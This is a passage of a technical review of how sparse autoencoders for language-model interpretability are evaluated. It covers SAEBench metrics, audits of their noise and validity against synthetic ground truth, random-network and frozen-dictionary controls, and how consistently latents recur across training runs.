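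RAVEL is the test in the earlier example, where Paris moves to Japan but its people still speak French. The suite uses cities (with their country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (with their country of birth, field and gender), and keeps the 500 names and 90 sentence templates on which the model does best. To change the country, it trains a mask with an on-off switch for every latent. Latents that are switched on take their values from "Tokyo", the others keep their values from "Paris", and the decoded result goes back into the model. Half of the 7,000 training examples train the mask to change the country, and the other half train it to leave the other attributes alone.

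RAVEL's overall score is the average of a cause score and an isolation score, both measured on 3,000 new examples. The cause score is how often intended changes succeed, and the isolation score is how often other attributes stay the same. For a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, which average to 0.706. If the SAE reconstructs well, a mask that transferred nothing would score about 0 on cause and nearly 1 on isolation, or about 0.5 overall. The SAE's 0.706 is a little over halfway from that baseline to the 0.87 reached by a method that Karvonen and colleagues trained, which learns its own directions for the task.

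SCR and TPP leave the model's output alone and act on classifiers. For SCR, the suite takes short biographies of, for example, professors and nurses, and trains a linear classifier on a biased set in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier can use either profession or gender. A second probe, trained to detect gender, identifies the latents that contribute most to gender, and the suite sets those to zero. It then measures how well the biased classifier tells professors from nurses on a balanced set with men and women in both jobs:

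$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the classifier after the deletion, the classifier before it, and a classifier trained directly on profession. If they are 0.69, 0.60 and 0.90, SCR is 0.30, meaning the deletion closed 30% of the accuracy gap between the original classifier and the one trained on profession.

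TPP needs no biased data. The suite trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and finds the latents that matter most to each. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the deletion of the latents for class $i$:

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

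(Karvonen and colleagues print the differences in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative.) If deleting each class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the other probes by 2 points, TPP is 0.18.

SAEBench deletes latents because deletion is a stricter test than steering. A researcher can often change a model's behaviour by amplifying one or two latents, even when many others also encode the concept, but deletion removes a concept only if the chosen latents contain all of it. The result also depends on how many latents the researcher deletes. The suite tries 5 to 500 and uses 20 for its main results because a person could inspect that many by hand. The designs ranked similarly with 5 to 50 deletions, but not with 500.

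### Comparison without a pass mark

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into a total score, because the metrics differ in scale and noise and users care about different things, so any weighting would be arbitrary. They ask researchers to train each new design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable SAEs of existing designs, and to compare the whole curves.

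The curves matter because many metrics depend on L0. RAVEL and TPP favoured SAEs with more than 400 active latents, while explanations tended to score better for sparser SAEs. A design tested at a single point could score higher on RAVEL just because more of its latents were active. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. A curve can show that one design outperforms another at a given sparsity, but not whether either is good enough to use.

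Answering that second question requires competitor baselines, which the suite handles less thoroughly. Karvonen and colleagues state that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks, and that they kept those tasks for coverage. The appendix they cite for details describes one baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses activations along the directions in which they vary most. It gives the 0.87 for RAVEL but does not list the tasks on which a baseline won. Elsewhere they report that Gemma Scope SAEs got clearly better explanation scores than PCA components or individual neurons, and that the SAEs' lead over PCA in sparse probing grew as $k$ rose from 1 to 5.

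The suite's best-known result concerns Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct each activation several times, using progressively larger parts of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, with $m$ taking values such as 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Because the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, they tend to learn general concepts, and splitting a concept into fragments improves the training objective less. On Gemma-2-2B, at the largest dictionary size and ordinary sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. They did slightly worse than several other designs on reconstruction. Larger dictionaries made absorption and SCR results worse for most designs, but those of Matryoshka SAEs stayed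 about the same or improved.

A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected this design, which is the main argument for the other metrics. However, the design's advantage shrank or disappeared with smaller dictionaries, and its SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. The authors suspect that this smaller model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

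### The minimum reliable difference

Karvonen and colleagues wanted every metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves that, but the choice of seed still affects the score, for example by changing which latents are given to the judge. Chanin ran each metric once with each of five seeds on the same unchanged Gemma Scope SAE, so any spread in the scores had to come from the benchmark.

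He turned the spread into a rule for comparing two SAEs that a researcher has tested once each. If a metric's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the difference between two scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, a gap would have to exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$, to be significant at the 5% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate, $s$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with the matching value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.776:

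$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s$$

A smaller gap than this could easily be noise.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
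| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 deletions, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score. With 10 deletions, it exceeds the score. The mean is 0.025 and the same formula gives about 0.04, so one run of each SAE could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero. For sparse probing at $k=1$, the setting that SAEBench emphasises, the minimum reliable difference is 3.5 percentage points, which is large for a metric whose scores lie close together.

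Running each SAE $S$ times reduces the noise, and the threshold becomes $t \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ now has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The audit gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which omit the $\sqrt{2}$ in its own formula, so readers who use those figures will accept some gaps that are too small. For sparse probing at $k=1$, three runs lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.020. For automated interpretability, choosing the same latents every time halved the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002.

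These thresholds are rules of thumb. The noise differed by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs that Chanin tested, which came from three model families. The 5% error rate also applies only to a single comparison. Comparing all seven SAEBench designs with each other takes 21 comparisons, and about one would look significant even if the designs were equally good.

### Scores during training

Repeating a benchmark on one SAE does not capture a larger source of variation, the randomness in training the SAE. Chanin therefore trained two more groups of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at intervals.

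The first group had four SAEs, chosen to differ from one another. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Each pair had one SAE with a target L0 of 50 and one with a target of 100. During 1.5 billion tokens of training, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score rose for all four. TPP rose for all four with 10 deletions or fewer and fell for all four with 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four with 50 or more deletions, and it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs with only 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

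Chanin calls 10 deletions the canonical setting for both metrics, but Karvonen and colleagues present their results for 20. At 20, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, and TPP fell for one of four SAEs.

A score that falls during training is evidence against the metric only if training makes SAEs better. Training improves the reconstruction loss, but that loss is also a proxy, and it can reward absorption. The training curves alone can't rule out that an SAE reconstructs better while separating concepts less well, in which case SCR and TPP should fall.

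The second group consisted of four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many dictionary sizes the loss used at each training step, the kind of small change that researchers usually want to evaluate. Chanin trained each variant three times from different seeds and split the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between training runs of one variant, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. He also simulated the experiment 5,000 times with random numbers to see what noise alone would produce. The share due to variants exceeded 20% in fewer than one simulation in a thousand.

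Only 7 of the 34 scores passed that 20% mark. Four measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are the overall RAVEL score and two settings of sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that the maintainers added to SAEBench after publication. For ordinary sparse probing at $k=1$, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. If someone trained each variant once and picked the one that scored best on that metric, the choice would depend mostly on the training seed.

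The four variants may be about equally good at what the other 27 scores measure, so those scores are not necessarily bad metrics. The average rank correlation between informative metrics was only 0.08 for these similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 for the four dissimilar ones, but such disagreement is expected if the variants are nearly equal. Either way, the suite cannot guide choices between SAEs this similar from a single training run.

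### Comparison with known features

To find out whether a higher score means a better SAE, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality. He used the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*. Each of its 16,384 features has a roughly random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, and each activation is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero, and on average 34 features fire at once. Some features tend to fire together, whereas those in the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used were independent. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees, which imitate hierarchies such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together.

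The benchmark measures true quality in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, in the arrangement that gives the highest total similarity, and averages the similarity within the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The other measure is the F1 score described earlier, which compares when a latent fires with when its closest feature does. A latent that points the right way but fires too often can have a good MCC and a poor F1.

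On this data, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance, much as they had done well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When the experimenters reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed worse, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better even as their MCC and F1 fell. They did this by using accidental overlaps between features, which improves reconstruction without identifying the features.

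Chanin then took 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, and wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A sparse probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is firing. He assumed that an SAE of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. Tasks about the rarer features served as a negative control, since a good metric should not reward an SAE for features it does not track. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC:

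| Metric | Latents used or deleted | Frequent features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

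Sparse probing scores track true quality fairly well but saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features and would have passed a threshold set there, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP fails this test. With 10 deletions it is unrelated to MCC, and it follows the control tasks more closely than the real ones.

The evidence on SCR is more mixed than Chanin's advice to avoid it suggests. With 10 deletions, its correlation of 0.65 is close to sparse probing's, and in a smaller comparison the correlation remained positive with 20. But Chanin also included an oracle with exactly correct directions and firings, and SCR with 10 deletions ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR could therefore penalise further improvement once SAEs became very good. Its formula already scales scores against a floor and a ceiling, but this did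 not prevent the misranking.

The audit does not establish why the oracle did badly, but it may have been because a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted feature in one or two latents, so any further deletions remove useful information. With 500 deletions, nearly all would remove useful information, which would fit the strongly negative correlation.

Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, in which features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He regards this variation as a further failure, but each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so each correlation is very rough.

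### The most reliable metric and its blind spot

The sae-probes metric, which takes its tasks from a study comparing SAEs with ordinary probes, came out best. It uses 113 datasets where sparse probing uses five, so the quirks of any one dataset matter less. It also chooses the strength of the classifier's regularisation (a penalty on large weights) by cross-validation, trying several strengths on held-out parts of the training data. The standard deviation between seeds at $k=1$ was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing. It was also clearly better than the other metrics at telling the four different SAEs apart, except for reconstruction error, which was better than sae-probes. Chanin credits both the additional datasets and the cross-validation, but does not separate their effects.

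One of his control experiments reveals a serious gap in what sae-probes can detect. He took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent fired exactly as before but added back another latent's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0. These are the scores on a reduced version of the suite:

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
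| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Ruining a dictionary's directions does not lower its score on either kind of sparse probing or on automated interpretability, because these metrics use only the latents' activations. A good score therefore supports the claim that a latent fires on a certain kind of text, but not the claim that adding or removing its direction will change the model accordingly. The random SAE's scores are also a better baseline than 0 or 0.5. An SAE that scores 0.75 on sae-probes may have learned nothing, and the random SAE's 0.694 on explanations is close to what a judge could get by always answering "does not fire".

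RAVEL and SCR scores fall sharply when the directions are shuffled, as they should. TPP falls too, but its score for the original SAE varied by 0.029 between runs, so the drop is less certain. Chanin advises abandoning SCR and TPP, which leaves RAVEL as the only recommended metric, apart from reconstruction, that reacted to the shuffled directions. He could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model with real facts and automated interpretability needs real text. He did not audit absorption or unlearning.

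The checks he could make are only as good as the artificial data, and he is also the lead author of that benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. The paper describes the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, while one that succeeds still needs testing there. Decode Research, which maintains the software, presents it as a complement to SAEBench. Failure to track the truth on this data is evidence against a proxy, but a proxy that succeeds might still go wrong on Gemma.

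Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs keep three of their five wins, on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The artificial data add separate evidence that they recover true features better than the other designs do. The audit therefore weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but does not overturn it. No SAEBench score can yet establish which of the four Matryoshka variants is best.

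## Control experiments with random networks and random dictionaries

Several studies focus on controls like Chanin's random SAE, which showed how high an untrained artifact can score. They randomise either the network that an SAE describes or the SAE itself. The design comes from research on image classifiers, where *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used it to test saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation.

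### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map that outlined the bird in a photo looked like a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all.

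The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the saliency map at each stage. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the right ones. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce different maps in both tests.

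Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures, so the outline of the bird came from the photograph.

Some results depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the values when comparing maps. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed a recognisable bird after randomisation, because the input contains the bird, but the signs were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison kept the signs, and stayed high when it dropped them.

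A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome also depends on the test images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. In a photograph of a single bird, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both outline the bird, which leaves little room for them to differ. A high score for a null baseline can therefore result from a flaw in the artifact, the metric or the test data.

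Adebayo and colleagues checked whether randomisation changes the artifact. The later SAE studies check whether it changes the artifact's score, which can stay the same even when the artifact changes completely.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents for every number in the activation, with 32 active at a time. They did this for five versions of each network:

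| Version | Token embeddings | Remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
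| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote explanations for 100 latents sampled from each SAE. The same model then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts were ones where the latent fires. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained network had a clearer lead in small models such as Pythia-70M. Explained variance followed a similar pattern, with the random networks closer to the trained one than to the noise control.

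The noise control has trained weights but no consistent embedding for any token, and its latents score near chance. The random networks have untrained weights but give a token the same embedding every time it occurs, and their latents score well. A consistent embedding for each token is therefore enough for a good explanation score.

Heap and colleagues found further evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens a latent responds to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in the texts used to explain it. The entropy is

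$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on the token "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later latents respond to more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the noise control had the highest entropy and its latents were inexplicable. To be a candidate for an abstract feature, a latent also needs a good explanation score.

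Explanations of a random network's latents can be accurate. A latent may in fact fire on the token "the", and the explanation "fires on the token 'the'" should then score high. That score does not show that the network learned anything in training.

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on SAEs for the trained and randomly initialised versions of Pythia-1B. The trained network's SAEs generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP. This result is more favourable than the previous one but compatible with it.

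First, the suite measures more than Heap and colleagues did. Sparse probing requires latents that detect a text's topic or a person's profession, and a latent that fires on one token does this poorly, even though it is easy to explain. Second, the random networks were probably different. Heap and colleagues found that networks at initialisation resembled trained ones less than re-randomised networks did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights and re-randomising preserves that size. Karvonen and colleagues compared the trained network only with an initialised one. Third, "similar" and "significantly higher" can describe the same gap, because a difference can exceed the noise and still be small compared with the distance from chance.

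Karvonen and colleagues point out that the accuracy losses TPP measures are hard to compare between the random and trained networks, because probes on the random network start from a much lower accuracy. A weak probe has less accuracy to lose, but it also tends to have more texts near its decision boundary, where a small change can flip the answer. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that most of the suite's metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network.

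### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network unchanged and randomised the SAE. They began with the artificial activations described earlier, on which TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%.

In an easier version of the experiment, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, with an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

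TopK's success shows that the features are recoverable from this data, so the other three designs must have failed because of how they select latents or how training went. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, whereas BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to this stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test the explanation separately. On real activations, though, TopK was no better than the other designs at beating random baselines.

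Random directions may be a poor substitute for those in a language model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a test did not behave as expected on a sum of random vectors, but worked on artificial data built from a real SAE's directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since real features may also have structure that helps an SAE find them.

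They therefore repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated and hierarchical, and measured the mean cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825, JumpReLU 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375. A random dictionary of similar size would score roughly 0.13 in 768 dimensions, so all four had learned something.

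This ranking conflicts with the results in *SynthSAEBench* itself, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. Korznikov and colleagues carried over the settings from their own experiment and used a measure that lets several features share one latent, while *SynthSAEBench* pairs features and latents one to one. Either difference might explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, anyone who claims that one design recovers true features better than another should state the training settings.

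### Frozen dictionaries

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions stay random, so training can adjust only the threshold at which each latent fires and the direction it adds back.
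- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The latents' directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They trained all of them on 500 million tokens, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
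|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (RAVEL, 0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on probing. Choosing the best baseline for each metric is fair if the aim is to show that no single metric can establish that an SAE is good, because one bad artifact with a good score on each metric is enough to show that. But no single baseline matches the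 trained SAE on every metric.

The fully frozen versions do much worse on reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder's score was partly due to how Korznikov and colleagues chose its random directions, which they drew from a distribution fitted to real activations. With directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, the frozen decoder reached only 0.46.

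On RAVEL, a mask that transfers nothing scores about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, close to that floor, while the frozen encoder scored 0.641, nearly two-thirds of the way from the floor to the trained SAE's score. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came within 0.05 of those scores, but this means little because the trained SAEs had barely succeeded at the task.

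The fully frozen baselines have their strongest result on sparse probing. The frozen decoder's improvement over random guessing (0.50) is 87% of the trained SAE's. That share falls to about 59% when improvement is measured from 0.65, the score Karvonen and colleagues got with a classifier on a single dimension of Gemma's residual stream. The frozen encoder scored 0.638, no better than that classifier.

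Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the trained SAEs were significantly better than each frozen variant, in 30 comparisons per metric. The difference was significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for RAVEL. It was not significant in the other 19 of the 60 probing and RAVEL comparisons, which is closer to a third than to the "roughly a quarter" they report. These 19 results are weak evidence that the frozen variants match the trained SAEs, because each test had only three seeds per variant. With the spread seen in sparse probing, a test with three seeds would often fail to detect a true gap of 0.03.

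### How much soft freezing allows

The soft-frozen decoder produces most of the close matches, so much depends on how random its directions really are. Take a latent whose starting direction is the unit vector $r$, and a feature whose direction is the unit vector $t$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so assume $r \cdot t = 0$. Training could move the latent to

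$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This vector has length 1, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8, which satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. More generally, a latent that must keep a cosine of $\tau$ with its starting direction can reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ with any direction orthogonal to it.

A cosine of 0.6 is far above chance, since the cosine between two random directions in this space has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. The best match for a feature among all 73,728 starting directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09, and a latent starting there could reach 0.67.

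Korznikov and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the probability of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a soft-frozen latent pointing exactly at an arbitrary feature, but not one pointing partly toward it, which may be enough to score well.

They also tightened the constraint. The table combines their results with the geometric limit from the formula. The last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions:

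| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with an orthogonal feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the RAVEL score falls between the 0.80 and 0.95 settings. The larger drop comes in the last step, where fixing the directions completely lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the RAVEL score by 0.12. This suggests that the small learned part of each direction accounts for much of the performance.

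Small learned parts can add up when an intervention uses many latents at once, as RAVEL's mask does. Suppose $m$ latents each move as far as they can towards the same feature $t$ from unrelated starting directions. In their sum, the parts along $t$ grow in proportion to $m$, while the random parts grow only with $\sqrt{m}$. The sum has a cosine with $t$ of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-\tau^2)}{\tau^2 + m(1-\tau^2)}}$$

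At $\tau = 0.95$, each latent has a cosine of only 0.31 with the feature, but the sum of 20 latents has a cosine of 0.83. Nobody has shown that the soft-frozen SAEs work this way. If they do, a high RAVEL score would be evidence that the latents together contain the right information, but it would not support a claim about any one latent. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer individual latents, so a dictionary that works only collectively would not serve its main purpose.

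Freezing the decoder is also an odd control for sparse probing and automated interpretability. Both metrics depend on the encoder, which is still trained in both decoder baselines, and Chanin's shuffled SAE showed that neither metric depends on the latents' directions. Freezing the encoder is a better control for these metrics, and that baseline did clearly worse on both.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen SAE's limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the ordinary SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, against a final value of 0.86, and most of its directions had barely moved. After 10%, their cosines with the starting values were concentrated near 0.8. A soft-frozen SAE may therefore resemble an ordinary SAE early in training more than it resembles a random dictionary. This would still be a problem for the metrics, because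 they would stop improving long before the directions settle.

The first version of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the current version, they describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and say they are not a verdict against SAEs. Their conference abstract also limits the failure on artificial data to three of the four designs. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. If a handicapped SAE scores as well as a trained one, the score can't show that the trained SAE found real features, but the trained SAE may still have found them.

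### Repeatability across training runs

If an SAE finds the features that a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

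Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Under this rule, an SAE shares all its latents with a reordered copy of itself, and two random dictionaries of this size share practically none.

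The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in a single SAE. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in no other.

The cutoff of 0.7 is less arbitrary than many in this field, because it falls between two distinct groups of similarities, one high and one low. The result still depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. ReLU SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

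Latents that appeared with more random seeds had better explanation scores on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, although the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something unrelated. A high explanation score is therefore poor evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

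Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations and shouldn't count as a complete list of the network's features. The differences between runs may be less chaotic than they look from the percentages. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and lay in subspaces that recurred between runs. These results agree with the findings that Hu and colleagues cite.

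Ghosh and colleagues themselves varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with a small fraction of the data, and sparse probing stayed broadly similar. Other SAEBench scores went up or down without a consistent trend. The latents told a different story. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

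| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The scores can thus be close to their final values when only 2% of the latents match those of the reference. This is consistent with SAEBench scores leveling off while the directions are still changing.

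The experiment has no ceiling for comparison, because Ghosh and colleagues do not report what percentage of latents two SAEs share when both train on 500 million tokens from different seeds. If that figure were about 30%, the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens would already be as close to the reference as a second SAE trained on the full 500 million.

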